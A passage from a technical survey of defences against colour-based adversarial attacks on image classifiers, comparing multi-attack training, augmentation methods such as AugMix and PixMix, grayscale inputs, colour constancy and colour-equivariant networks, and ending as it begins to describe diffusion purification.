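The average and maximum strategies resist recolouring almost as well as a model trained on ReColorAdv alone (65.0%). The maximum strategy often selects StAdv because it is hard to resist. Compared with the average strategy, this doubles accuracy under StAdv but lowers accuracy against L-infinity changes by 14 points.

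The best union accuracy, 21.4%, is about the same as that of self-bounded PAT (21.9%), which used none of these attacks in training and took a quarter of the time. On ImageNet-100, the average and maximum strategies required too much compute to run. Random selection gave 0.9% union accuracy there and 32.5% accuracy under ReColorAdv, less than half of what training on ReColorAdv alone achieved.

Adding a second, similar attack to training also does little to improve robustness to attacks not used in training. Kang and colleagues showed this on ImageNet-UA by training jointly on L-infinity and L2 changes.

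Random selection doesn't always fail. In 2025, Dai and colleagues tested the same four attack types and measured union accuracies of 30.8% for random selection, 30.4% for the average strategy and 37.4% for the maximum strategy. They used a smaller L2 bound (0.5 instead of 1), a wider network and only 20 test steps for StAdv and ReColorAdv, and reported the best epoch of each run. Any of these differences could raise the accuracies, but they don't obviously explain why random selection improved so much more than the other strategies.

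### Adding attacks one after another

New attacks keep appearing, and retraining on the whole set each time takes a lot of compute. Dai and colleagues instead train a model on one attack for 100 epochs and then fine-tune it for ten epochs each time they add another, a method they call continual robust training. Their main CIFAR-10 sequence starts with L2 changes and adds StAdv, L-infinity changes and finally ReColorAdv.

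Fine-tuning on only the newest attack makes the model less robust to earlier ones. Accuracy under StAdv fell from 54.5% to 11.2% after the L-infinity step, then to 3.9% after the ReColorAdv step. The final model had 69.0% accuracy under recolouring, but its union accuracy was 2.5%.

A better method, which Dai and colleagues adapt from Croce and Hein, keeps the old attacks in the mix. It draws one attack per batch and picks each with a probability proportional to the model's recent loss under it:

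$$p_k=\frac{\text{err}_k}{\sum_j \text{err}_j}$$

Dai and colleagues combine this with the penalty from their initial training, which grows the further an attack moves the model's scores. Each cell in the table gives accuracy under ReColorAdv, then union accuracy over all four attacks, including those the model has not yet trained on.

| Attacks in training so far | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
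|---|---|---|
| L2 | 44.9% / 1.2% | 65.5% / 31.3% |
| L2, StAdv | 51.1% / 13.8% | 63.3% / 15.3% |
| L2, StAdv, L-infinity | 62.5% / 28.6% | 72.2% / 35.5% |
| L2, StAdv, L-infinity, ReColorAdv | 68.1% / 29.4% | 72.4% / 34.9% |

Training on ReColorAdv raises accuracy against that attack by 5.5 points without the penalty, but by only 0.2 points with it. The penalized model was already about as resistant to recolouring after training on pixel changes and StAdv. It also ends with higher clean accuracy, 87.6% against 86.6%. Models with stable scores therefore seem to need little extra training on small recolourings, though Dai and colleagues' 20-step test may miss weaknesses that a longer attack would find.

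The recolouring update took 3.4 hours, and the whole penalized sequence took 26.9 hours. Training on all four attacks from the start took 61.1 hours with the maximum strategy, which gave better union accuracy than the sequence, and 13.2 hours with random selection, which gave worse. The savings therefore depend on already having a trained model to update. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch gave better results than the sequence.

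### Whether training on one colour attack helps against another

Protection carries over between close variants of ReColorAdv. Laidlaw and Feizi trained their 2019 model on the CIELUV version and also tested it on the RGB version, which cut an undefended model's accuracy to 5.9%. Their model kept 43.5% accuracy on the RGB version, slightly less than its 45.8% on the CIELUV version.

Poursaeed and colleagues found that training on ReColorAdv, a recolouring attack, barely helped against StyleGAN edits, but training on StyleGAN edits gave most of the protection against ReColorAdv that training on ReColorAdv itself did. StyleGAN can change colours along with many other things, so training on its edits probably covers much of what ReColorAdv does.

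Neither Laidlaw and colleagues nor Hsiung and colleagues tested whether training on ReColorAdv protects against large hue shifts, the most important pairing for colour. It probably gives little protection, because ReColorAdv's changes are much smaller. By the standard conversion, turning the red pixel (200, 60, 60) into the yellow (200, 200, 60) lowers U by about 100 and raises V by about 55, while ReColorAdv can move each by at most 12. Even at the doubled bound, training would cover only a small part of that distance. The PAT models' poor results under hue rotation also suggest that protection would be limited.

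GAT should help somewhat against ReColorAdv, partly because its training includes L-infinity changes, which protect against it even on their own. But GAT's hue step turns every colour by the same angle, whereas ReColorAdv can shift reds one way and blues another, guided by gradients over 49,152 numbers. A model unaffected by uniform hue shifts may still be sensitive to small changes in how an image's colours relate to each other.

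## Colour jitter, AugMix, PixMix and other data augmentation

Data augmentation alters training images at random and usually keeps their labels. It takes much less compute than training on optimized colour attacks because it doesn't search for the most harmful alteration. It reduces clean accuracy only slightly and sometimes raises it. Random colour shifts protect well against an attacker who can adjust only two parameters. AugMix and PixMix greatly improve accuracy on blurred or noisy images but help much less against optimized attacks.

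### What each method does to a training image

Colour jitter changes the hue, saturation, brightness or contrast of the whole image by random amounts. The composite attack optimizes these same changes.

*AugMix* (2019) blends several altered copies of an image. By default it makes three copies and puts each through a chain of one to three random operations, such as rotating the image or reducing its number of colour levels. It then averages the copies with random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ and blends the average with the original x:

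$$x'=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{j=1}^{3}w_j\,c_j(x),\qquad w_1+w_2+w_3=1$$

Here c_j is chain j and m is a random number between 0 and 1. A long chain of operations can degrade a picture beyond recognition, and blending limits this damage.

AugMix also adds a consistency loss to the ordinary one. Let p₁ be the classifier's predicted probabilities for the original image, p₂ and p₃ those for two AugMix versions of it, and p̄ the average of the three. The added term is the Jensen-Shannon divergence

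$$\mathrm{JS}(p_1,p_2,p_3)=\tfrac13\sum_{k=1}^{3}\mathrm{KL}(p_k\,\|\,\bar p)$$

where KL measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The term is zero only when all three predictions agree.

AugMix leaves out operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, a test set of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, so it doesn't train on brightness or contrast shifts. It also has no hue rotation, but it does alter colours by solarizing, which inverts every channel value above a threshold. With the threshold at 128, the red pixel (200, 60, 60) becomes a dark gray (55, 60, 60).

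*PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) blends training images with intricate pictures that belong to no class. These are 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualizations, which are images that strongly activate chosen units of a neural network. The method starts with the training image or an altered copy and mixes in up to four more pictures, each either one of these patterns or another altered copy. Each step adds or multiplies pixel values with random weights. Because some of the fractals are under copyright, *MoireDB* (2025) proposes computer-generated moiré patterns instead.

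Stylized ImageNet uses a style-transfer network to repaint each training photograph with the texture and colours of another picture. The shapes stay the same, which should push the classifier to rely on them.

### Average-case and worst-case training

Let T be a set of alterations and P the distribution from which augmentation draws them. Augmentation minimizes the average loss over the draws, while adversarial training minimizes the loss under the worst alteration in T:

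$$\min_\theta\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{t\sim P}\,L\big(f_\theta(t(x_i)),y_i\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_\theta\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{t\in T}\,L\big(f_\theta(t(x_i)),y_i\big)$$

A model can do very well on random colour shifts and badly against an attacker who can try many of them. Suppose a random shift fools the model with probability 1%. If tries were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would succeed with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

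Real tries are not independent, because they all use the same image and some images are much easier to attack than others. After many failures on one image, the next try is likely to fail too. If a share qᵢ of all shifts fools the model on image i, then k random tries succeed on this share of the images:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[1-(1-q_i)^k\big]$$

If qᵢ is 1% for every image, this gives 63% for 100 tries. If one image in a hundred fails under every shift and the rest never fail, it gives 1% for any number of tries. Differences between images can only lower the total for a given average qᵢ, so 63% is the most that 100 random tries could achieve when the average is 1%.

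Hosseini and Poovendran's hue and saturation search shows that some images are harder to attack than others. Its first try fooled an ordinary VGG16 on just over 14% of images. If each try had independently had that chance of success on every image, 100 tries would have fooled the network on practically all of them, but it still classified 5.7% correctly after 1,000.

Worst-of-k training draws k random alterations of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. With k = 1 it is ordinary augmentation, and as k grows it approaches an exhaustive search, as *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) points out.

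### Training on random colour shifts

Hosseini and Poovendran also trained a VGG16 on the original CIFAR-10 images together with colour-shifted copies, drawing hue shifts from the whole colour wheel and saturation shifts from −1 to 1. This network had 69.1% accuracy under their search, compared with 5.7% for the ordinary VGG16, and 89.9% accuracy on clean images, compared with 93.6%. It is therefore more accurate overall when more than about 6% of inputs are attacked.

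The training shifts covered the whole range of the test attack, so the result shows protection against a known attack. Hosseini and Poovendran warn that a network made robust by augmentation may not have learned higher-level features of the images, and that theirs is probably vulnerable to other semantic attacks, though they didn't test any.

Volpi and Murino (2019), in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, tested augmentation against a wider range of colour changes on MNIST handwritten digits. Their attacker applies a sequence of three alterations chosen from 211 options, which include brightness, contrast and the strength of each RGB channel at various levels. Of the roughly 9.4 million possible combinations, the attacker looks for the one that most reduces accuracy on 1,000 test images, using either 10,000 random tries or an evolutionary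 search with 1,000 tries.

Some models trained on random combinations. For others, a repeated search found combinations that the current model handled badly and added them to the training set.

| Training | Clean | Random search | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 99.3% | 16.0% | 12.2% |
| random combinations | 99.3% | 94.1% | 92.7% |
| harmful combinations, found by random search | 99.2% | 97.7% | 97.9% |
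| harmful combinations, found by evolutionary search | 99.3% | 97.9% | 97.7% |

Random augmentation gives most of the protection here, and searching for harmful combinations adds four or five points. Neither noticeably lowers clean accuracy. But the test is fairly easy, because digits are simple and the attacker must use the same combination for every image. Choosing a separate combination for each image would do more damage.

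Training on randomly transformed images doesn't always protect a classifier, even when the attacker controls only a few numbers. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), the attacker chooses just a rotation angle and two shift distances. Training on randomly rotated and shifted images helped against random rotations and shifts but not significantly against the worst ones, and it sometimes lowered clean accuracy.

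Random colour changes can also lower accuracy where colour matters to the label. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) tested them on datasets whose test images differ systematically from the training images. They improved accuracy on most of the datasets but lowered it on CAMELYON17, where the task is to find tumours in stained tissue samples. The colour of the stain probably helps to identify the tumours.

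### Fixed corruptions and optimized attacks

Most evaluations of AugMix and PixMix use fixed corruptions, which are the same for every model. Hendrycks and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10 against these corruptions and against an optimized L-infinity attack, running AugMix without its consistency loss to save memory. Average error on the corrupted images was 26.4% with standard training, 12.4% with AugMix and 9.5% with PixMix. Error under the attack fell much less, from 91.3% with standard training to 86.8% with AugMix and 82.1% with PixMix, although the bound was only 2/255, a quarter of the usual size. On ImageNet, the same attack reduced the accuracy of every model they tested to zero.

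The first version of ImageNet-UA included ResNet-50s trained on augmented images without adversarial examples. Kang and colleagues scored them on the same relative scale as the Lp-trained models. The augmented models were trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but their predictions were limited to the 100 classes in the test, which explains their high clean accuracy. Patch Gaussian adds random noise to small patches of the training images.

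| Training | Clean | L1 | Elastic | JPEG | Fog | Snow | Gabor | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 94.2% | 20.1 | 24.9 | 1.8 | 15.8 | 11.9 | 4.9 | 13.2 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 94.6% | 22.8 | 26.0 | 1.8 | 16.2 | 12.5 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Patch Gaussian | 93.6% | 27.4 | 28.2 | 1.8 | 23.9 | 10.5 | 5.2 | 16.2 |
| AugMix | 95.1% | 34.3 | 38.8 | 1.8 | 28.6 | 24.7 | 11.1 | 23.2 |

AugMix improves the score against every attack except JPEG and raises clean accuracy by almost a point. It nearly doubles the score against fog, the only attack against which L2 training did not help. But its mean score is 23.2, less than half the best L2-trained model's 50.7. Training on stylized images barely helps.

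Kaufmann and colleagues included augmented models in their comparison of random and optimized patterns. The table shows why robustness to fixed corruptions is a poor predictor of robustness to optimized attacks. Corruption error is scaled so that AlexNet's is 100. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels, and DeepAugment passes images through a network with randomly perturbed weights.

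| ResNet-50 training | Error on ImageNet-C | Accuracy, random patterns | Accuracy, optimized patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 76.7 | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| AugMix | 65.7 | 59.1% | 3.5% |
| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 60.2% | 3.0% |
| Mixup | 69.2 | 59.9% | 4.8% |
| L2, bound 5 | 89.0 | 43.2% | 13.9% |

The augmented models do better than the L2-trained one on corruptions and random patterns but much worse on optimized ones. DeepAugment and AugMix together score 1.8% on the optimized patterns, less than either alone. Their combined clean accuracy is 75.8%, compared with 76.1% for the standard model. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes their labels, reaches about 6% on the optimized patterns and raises clean accuracy to 78.6%.

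Random augmentation probably helps less here than it did for Hosseini and Poovendran's VGG16 because the attacker controls far more variables, as with StyleGAN edits. In one test by Kaufmann and colleagues, accuracy was 74.1% when the attacker had 1,000 random tries per image and 7.2% when it used a gradient search. If 1,000 random tries on an image seldom find a harmful pattern, random augmentation will rarely produce one during training.

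### PixMix combined with adversarial training

Augmentation can also support adversarial training. Kaufmann and colleagues combined PixMix with TRADES training against L-infinity changes and tested the combination on the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-UA. The last column of the table gives the mean accuracy over eight optimized attacks.

| Training | Clean | Eight attacks |
|---|---|---|
| standard | 95.8% | 7.4% |
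| PixMix | 95.1% | 15.0% |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 89.3% | 37.3% |
| L-infinity, 4/255, and PixMix | 91.4% | 45.1% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 84.3% | 41.4% |
| L-infinity, 8/255, and PixMix | 87.1% | 47.4% |

Adding PixMix to L-infinity training raises both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, which few defenses against these attacks do. The model trained with PixMix alone used a smaller network, so its scores are not strictly comparable with the others. Part of the gain may come simply from more varied training data. Adversarial training at 4/255 on 50 million generated images did even better, with 92.4% clean accuracy and 51.5% under the eight attacks.

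### Adversarially chosen mixtures

*AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) keeps AugMix's random operations but searches for the most harmful way to blend the results. For each image, the attacker takes gradient steps on m and the weights w₁ to w₃ to raise the classifier's loss, ten on CIFAR and five on ImageNet.

The operations are still random, and Wang and colleagues show why that matters. They trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, and searched over different parts of the method:

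| What the search optimizes | Clean | Fixed corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| standard training, no search | 78.0% | 48.5% |
| AugMix, no search | 78.2% | 62.7% |
| the blending weights (AugMax) | 78.5% | 64.0% |
| the strength of each operation | 72.4% | 56.9% |
| both the strengths and the weights | 56.6% | 38.7% |
| an L-infinity pixel change | 60.9% | 47.7% |

Searching over the weights alone slightly improves both accuracies, but searching over more of the method lowers both sharply. AugMax's advantage over AugMix depends partly on a normalization layer that Wang and colleagues designed for AugMax. When both models used this layer, the advantage was only 0.9 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

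On ImageNet, AugMix and AugMax slightly lower the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18, from 69.8% with standard training to 68.1% with AugMix and 67.6% with AugMax. An epoch took 44 minutes with standard training, 60 with AugMix, 88 with AugMax and more than ten hours with PGD training.

In their closest test to a semantic attack, Wang and colleagues rotated and shifted each CIFAR-10 image in ten random ways and counted an error if the model misclassified any of the ten versions. A standard ResNeXt-29 had 30.3% accuracy, compared with 54.3% for AugMix and 63.2% for AugMax. AugMix's random operations include rotations and shifts, so this is another case where training with random changes helps against a few random tries of a similar change. Wang and colleagues did not run a colour attack.

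### The missing colour and texture tests

There seem to be few published tests of AugMix, PixMix or stylized training against optimized recolouring or texture transfer. ImageNet-UA's main score excludes its colour and texture attacks.

Tests with transferred images, which are built to fool one network and then tried on others, provide only some of the missing evidence. *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022) tried such images on a range of ImageNet classifiers, including two leading models on ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, toys and other renditions of objects. But a recolouring attack that succeeded on 89.7% of images against its source network fooled another standard network on only 9.1%, so a model can withstand transferred recolourings without any special robustness. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) reports a stronger transferred attack, with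 an average success rate of 48.1% against a set of defended models, compared with 22.8% for ReColorAdv.

More recent work has not settled the question either. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework in which people judge attacked images, includes Hosseini and Poovendran's search among its colour attacks, but with settings chosen for attacking a ResNet-50.

AugMix would probably give little protection against large hue shifts, since it never rotates hues in training. Checking this would take little compute because a hue attack sets only one number. An evaluator could try all 360 whole-degree rotations on every test image and count the images classified correctly under all of them.

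## Removing or normalizing colour: grayscale inputs, colour constancy and colour-equivariant networks

Augmentation teaches a network to tolerate colour changes by training it on many of them. A designer can also build in this tolerance by altering each image before it reaches the network or by altering the network's filters. Converting images to grayscale is the simplest of these methods and seems to be the only one that researchers have tested against an optimized colour attack, where it gave almost no protection.

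### What grayscale conversion cancels

Conversion to grayscale replaces a pixel's three channel values with one number, its luma:

$$Y=0.299R+0.587G+0.114B$$

Two colours become the same gray whenever their lumas match, so the conversion cancels only the changes for which

$$0.299\,\Delta R+0.587\,\Delta G+0.114\,\Delta B=0$$

Converting an image to grayscale hides a colour change only if the change preserves luma, and hue rotations rarely do. The red pixel (200, 60, 60) and the dark green pixel (60, 131, 60) both have a luma of 102, so repainting a red car in that green would leave its grayscale image unchanged. Turning the red pixel yellow raises its luma to 184, and turning it blue, (60, 60, 200), lowers it to 76. On a gray road with a luma of 120, the red car is slightly darker than the road and the yellow car is much lighter. The rotation to yellow therefore still reaches the network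 as a brightness change of 82 steps on the car alone, while the brightness shift in the composite attack of Hsiung and colleagues can't exceed 51.

Some attacks leave lightness unchanged. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) shifts an image's colours slightly in space but leaves the luma as it was. The paper acknowledges that grayscale conversion could stop the attack, with some loss of clean accuracy, but adds that an attacker could respond with small changes to the luma. ColorFool and the colorization attack of Bhattad and colleagues also keep lightness fixed. A network that used only that lightness channel would receive the same image before and after either attack, apart from rounding and clipping, but an adaptive attacker would change the lightness instead.

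### Grayscale networks under ReColorAdv

Laidlaw and Feizi trained ResNet-32 networks that convert every CIFAR-10 image to grayscale as their first step. The conversion is a weighted sum, so an attacker can compute gradients through it without any special technique. The table compares these networks with networks that receive colour images.

| Training | Input | Clean | ReColorAdv | ReColorAdv, RGB version | L-infinity, 8/255 | StAdv |
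|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | colour | 92.2% | 3.0% | 5.9% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| standard | grayscale | 88.3% | 4.1% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| on ReColorAdv | colour | 88.7% | 45.8% | 43.5% | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| on ReColorAdv | grayscale | 85.8% | 38.9% | 40.8% | 4.2% | 2.5% |

Grayscale inputs lower the standard network's clean accuracy by 3.9 points and raise its accuracy under ReColorAdv by 1.1 points. For the network trained on ReColorAdv, they lower clean accuracy by 2.9 points and accuracy under the attack by 6.9 points. The L-infinity-trained network, which had colour inputs and no training on recolourings, reached 50.6% under the attack, higher than either of the other networks with colour or grayscale inputs.

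Converting inputs to grayscale weakens ReColorAdv only a little, because the attack can change lightness as well as hue. It can lighten a mid-gray pixel by nearly twice the usual L-infinity bound, and a standard network fails under much smaller changes than that. It can also create edges in the grayscale image. A red and a green with the same luma convert to the same gray, but the attack can lighten the red and darken the green before the conversion. Grayscale conversion does not weaken L-infinity attacks. The three luma weights sum to 1, so raising every channel by 8 raises the gray value by 8.

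It is less clear why grayscale hurts the network trained on ReColorAdv. Perhaps a network with colour inputs has more cues left to use when the attack corrupts some of them. The experiment trained one small network per row, and training on ReColorAdv worked much better in the later study by Laidlaw and colleagues, so the 6.9-point gap may not hold for better-trained models. The paper does not include a model that combines grayscale inputs with L-infinity training.

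### What discarding colour costs on clean images

Converting images to grayscale may reduce clean accuracy less than it did in 2019. Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette (2024), in *Learning Color Equivariant Representations*, trained ResNets on colour and grayscale versions of six datasets. Grayscale raised the error from 7.9% to 8.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 32.7% to 33.8% on Caltech-101. It made almost no difference on CIFAR-100 and STL-10, and lowered the error from 25.4% to 24.7% on Stanford Cars and from 31.5% to 30.4% on Oxford Pets. All six differences are smaller than the spread the paper reports alongside them.

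Removing colour lowers accuracy far more when colour is part of the label. In *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023) coloured MNIST digits red, green or blue and made each of the 30 digit-colour pairs a class. Some classes had many more training images than others. An ordinary network scored 71.6%, and the same network with grayscale inputs scored 24.2%. A program that read every digit correctly and guessed the colour would score 33%.

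Training for robustness to lighting can also leave a robot unable to distinguish colours, which matters when it has to pick up an object of a named colour. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) studies attacks that shine a spotlight on the scene to disrupt vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. The paper's defense, ChromaGuard, varies brightness, saturation, contrast and sharpness widely during training but never hue. On a task that depends on colour, the trained model succeeded in 88.8% of attempts under attack. With narrower variation it succeeded in only 45.0%, but it still never picked up an object of the wrong colour when there was no attack. Because hue stays fixed, the training does not teach the model to resist hue shifts, so this defense suits attacks with light but not attacks that recolour the object.

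### Colour constancy as preprocessing

Colour constancy is the ability to see an object as having the same colour under different lights. Cameras imitate it with white balance, which estimates the colour of the light and removes it. In the simplest model, a coloured light multiplies each channel by its own factor and turns (R, G, B) into (aR, bG, cB). The gray-world method assumes that the average colour of a scene is gray, so it divides each channel by its mean over the image:

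$$\frac{aR}{\operatorname{mean}(aR)}=\frac{R}{\operatorname{mean}(R)}$$

The factor a multiplies both the red values and their mean, so it cancels out. The normalization therefore exactly undoes any global scaling of the channels, as long as no value has reached the limit of 255. It would also undo the contrast change in the composite attack, which multiplies every channel by the same factor, but not the brightness change, which adds a constant.

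Channel scaling cannot undo a colour map that changes different colours in different ways. Suppose a hue rotation turns the red car yellow, (200, 200, 60), and leaves the road gray, (120, 120, 120). Multiplying the green channel by 0.3 would make the car red again, but it would also turn the road purple, (120, 36, 120). ReColorAdv causes the same problem on a smaller scale.

Gray-world also introduces a new vulnerability, because recolouring the background changes the channel means and therefore the corrected colour of an object the attacker hasn't touched.

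In *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, Afifi and Brown (2019) tested colour correction on photographs with wrong white balance. They simulated this camera error on ImageNet images, which lowered the accuracy of six standard networks by 10 to 11 points. Scaling the colour channels was not enough to repair the images, because cameras apply further nonlinear processing after white balance. They therefore used a polynomial map, in which each corrected value also depends on squares and products of the original values. An algorithm picks the map for each photograph by finding example images with similar colour distributions.

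A more realistic test used 518 raw photographs of CIFAR-10 objects, processed with correct and incorrect white balance. SmallNet is a small convolutional network, and the "miscoloured copies" in the table are training images with simulated white-balance errors.

| Network | Training images | Correct white balance | Wrong white balance | Wrong, then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | originals | 79.2% | 73.4% | 77.2% |
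| AlexNet | originals and miscoloured copies | 79.9% | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| SmallNet | originals | 46.7% | 40.4% | 46.1% |
| SmallNet | originals and miscoloured copies | 49.4% | 49.6% | 48.4% |

Colour correction recovered about two thirds of AlexNet's lost accuracy and nine tenths of SmallNet's. Training on miscoloured copies did better, and correcting the test images then added nothing. The test used only a handful of colour errors per photograph, all tints of the kind that correction aims to remove. Afifi and Brown ran no optimized attack. An attacker with full knowledge of the system could target the lookup that chooses the correction as well as the classifier, since that choice depends on the colours of the attacker's image.

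### Edge maps that ignore the light

Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*, put the normalization inside the network. Their colour-invariant convolution, CIConv, replaces the network's input with a map of edges. It computes three weighted sums of R, G and B at each pixel: an intensity E and two colour differences, E_λ and E_λλ. The version called W then measures how fast these change across the image, relative to the intensity:

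$$W^2=\sum_{d\in\{x,y\}}\frac{E_d^2+E_{\lambda d}^2+E_{\lambda\lambda d}^2}{E^2}$$

The subscript d denotes the rate of change in direction d, computed after smoothing the image with a width that the network learns. Doubling the light intensity doubles every quantity in the fraction before squaring, so W stays the same. The layer takes the logarithm of W², normalizes it over the image and outputs the result as a single channel.

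One other version also cancels shadows and shading, and another cancels the colour of the light too. Both did worse than W because they miss edges between weakly coloured regions and amplify noise in dark ones.

On photographs of ten kinds of object, a ResNet-18 trained only on daytime images had 80.4% accuracy by day and 48.3% at night. With W, it had 81.5% and 59.7%. Converting the images to grayscale gave 80.7% and 51.4%, so discarding colour again did not reduce daytime accuracy.

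W has no built-in resistance to hue rotation, but it loses some of the information that a hue rotation changes. By the paper's formulas, turning the red car yellow on its gray road weakens the car's outline by a little under half but doesn't move it. The change would also reverse the contrast in a grayscale network's input, but not in W, because squaring removes the sign.

In a 2023 comparison by Lengyel and colleagues, a ResNet-18 with CIConv scored 65.8% on unaltered ImageNet images and 64.6% averaged over hue shifts around the whole colour wheel. The ordinary network fell from 69.7% to 54.7%. CIConv reduced clean accuracy much more on small images, from 93.7% to 75.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 71.3% to 38.8% on CIFAR-100, probably because a 32 by 32 image has too little detail to be recognisable as an edge map. On Stanford Cars, CIConv raised clean accuracy by three points.

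Neither paper attacked a CIConv network with an optimized search. Such a network might well be easier to fool with small pixel changes than an ordinary one, because W responds to relative differences. A change of 8 steps is 4% of a pixel value of 200 but 80% of a value of 10, so an L-infinity attacker could create strong false edges in dark areas.

### Sharing filters across hues

A colour-equivariant network keeps colour information and tries to treat all hues alike. Lengyel and colleagues treat a hue shift as a rotation of RGB space about the line of grays, where R = G = B. In the first layer, the network applies each filter ψ in n versions, each rotated by another 360/n degrees. Let H(k) be the rotation by k such steps and x the colours that the filter covers. The response of version k is x · H(k)ψ. If someone rotates the image's hue by m steps, the response becomes

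$$H(m)x\cdot H(k)\psi \;=\; x\cdot H(k-m)\psi$$

because rotating both vectors by the same amount leaves their product unchanged. The n responses are the same numbers as before in a shifted order. Later layers preserve this order, and near the end the network pools over the n versions, which makes the order irrelevant.

With three versions, the rotations reorder the colour channels, so a filter that measures redness has copies that measure greenness and blueness. On the red pixel (200, 60, 60), the three respond with 200, 60 and 60. A hue shift of 120 degrees turns the pixel green, (60, 200, 60), and the responses become 60, 200 and 60. Max pooling gives 200 both times. A shift of 60 degrees to yellow gives 200, 200 and 60, which is not a reordering of the original responses, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

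Lengyel and colleagues compared colour-equivariant networks, which they call CEConv, with ordinary ResNets that have about the same number of parameters. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then average accuracy over hue shifts from −180 to 180 degrees. "Two stages" means that only the first two stages are equivariant, and "jitter" means that training used colour jitter.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers-102 | ImageNet |
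|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 93.7% / 85.3% | 71.3% / 47.0% | 66.8% / 13.4% | 69.7% / 54.7% |
| CEConv, two stages | 93.9% / 91.4% | 72.2% / 62.1% | 68.4% / 33.3% | 70.0% / 62.3% |
| ordinary, AugMix | 94.1% / 88.0% | 72.6% / 51.4% | 75.5% / 16.0% | not tested |
| ordinary, jitter | 93.0% / 92.9% | 69.2% / 69.1% | 68.8% / 68.4% | 69.4% / 67.1% |
| CEConv, two stages, jitter | 93.9% / 93.8% | 71.4% / 71.3% | 71.7% / 71.4% | 69.4% / 68.7% |

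Equivariance does not reduce clean accuracy here, and it helps under hue shifts, but jitter alone helps more, especially on flowers. Combining them works best. The equivariant network also needs less jitter, because jitter only has to cover the angles between the built-in rotations. As expected, AugMix does little for the ordinary network, because it never rotates hues. The two-stage equivariant ResNet-18 needs about twice as many multiplications as the ordinary one, and a fully equivariant one needs nearly three times as many.

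Discarding colour can work better than keeping it. In another MNIST test, each digit had its own typical hue with random variation around it. Once the standard deviation of the hue reached 48 degrees, a network that pooled colour away beat one that kept it.

### Exact equivariance, and shifts it does not cover

Rotating a filter or an image in RGB can produce values outside the valid range, and the network's rotations then no longer exactly match the image's. In 2024, Yang and colleagues avoided this by making hue-shifted copies of the image in HSL (hue, saturation and lightness) instead of rotating the filters. This reduced the mismatch more than a thousandfold for a network with four hue shifts. On computer-drawn solids whose hues differed from those in training, that network made no errors, while an ordinary one got 51% wrong.

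They also built networks equivariant to saturation. On CAMELYON17, the tissue images on which random colour changes had lowered accuracy, a saturation-equivariant network cut the error at a new hospital from 28.9% to 16.1%. An equivariant network can handle differences in staining without being trained to ignore colour. But the network equivariant to both hue and saturation had 10.7% error on CIFAR-10, against 7.9% for an ordinary ResNet.

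Saturation is harder than hue because it has a minimum and a maximum instead of forming a circle. Adding to the saturation of a vivid pixel pushes it past the maximum, and clipping then destroys information. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance*, bend the interval into a circle. They represent a saturation s between 0 and 1 by an angle θ:

$$s=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sin\theta$$

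Shifting θ always gives a value within the valid range. The networks' average saturation equivariance error was about 0.000005, compared with 0.445 for the 2024 design. They treat lightness the same way as saturation.

The word "perfect" in their title applies to shifts of the angle, but the composite attack multiplies saturation instead. A factor of 0.7 moves the angle by about 17 degrees for a pixel with a saturation of 0.5 and by about 38 degrees for one with 0.9. Because the angle moves by different amounts for different pixels, no single shift matches the change, and the guarantee doesn't hold for this attack.

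Exact hue equivariance does limit an attacker. A network that pools over four exact hue shifts gives the same output for an image and for its copies rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees in hue, so a rotation of 60 degrees has the same effect as one of 30 degrees the other way. This leaves the attacker a quarter of the colour wheel to search, which still allows changes far larger than the usual Lp bounds.

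There seems to be no published white-box attack on a colour-equivariant network. ReColorAdv would be a natural one to try, and the grayscale result suggests it would succeed. Removing hue entirely gained only 1.1 points in that test, and an equivariant network still responds to the lightness changes that remained effective. Published averages are a poor guide to worst-case accuracy under a uniform hue shift. Without jitter, accuracy on Flowers-102 peaks at shifts of −120, 0 and 120 degrees and drops at the angles in between, which an attacker would choose.

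## Diffusion purification and how it holds up under adaptive attack

Diffusion purification also alters the image before classification, but it tries to undo the attacker's changes instead of discarding colour. A diffusion model slightly redraws the input, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The defender doesn't have to retrain the classifier or guess the type of attack. The best-known version, DiffPure, at first seemed to beat adversarial training against small pixel changes. Stronger attacks have since removed most of that advantage, and a short calculation suggests that the noise DiffPure adds does little to hide a recolouring.

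### How DiffPure works

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, start by mixing the input image x_a with random Gaussian noise ε:

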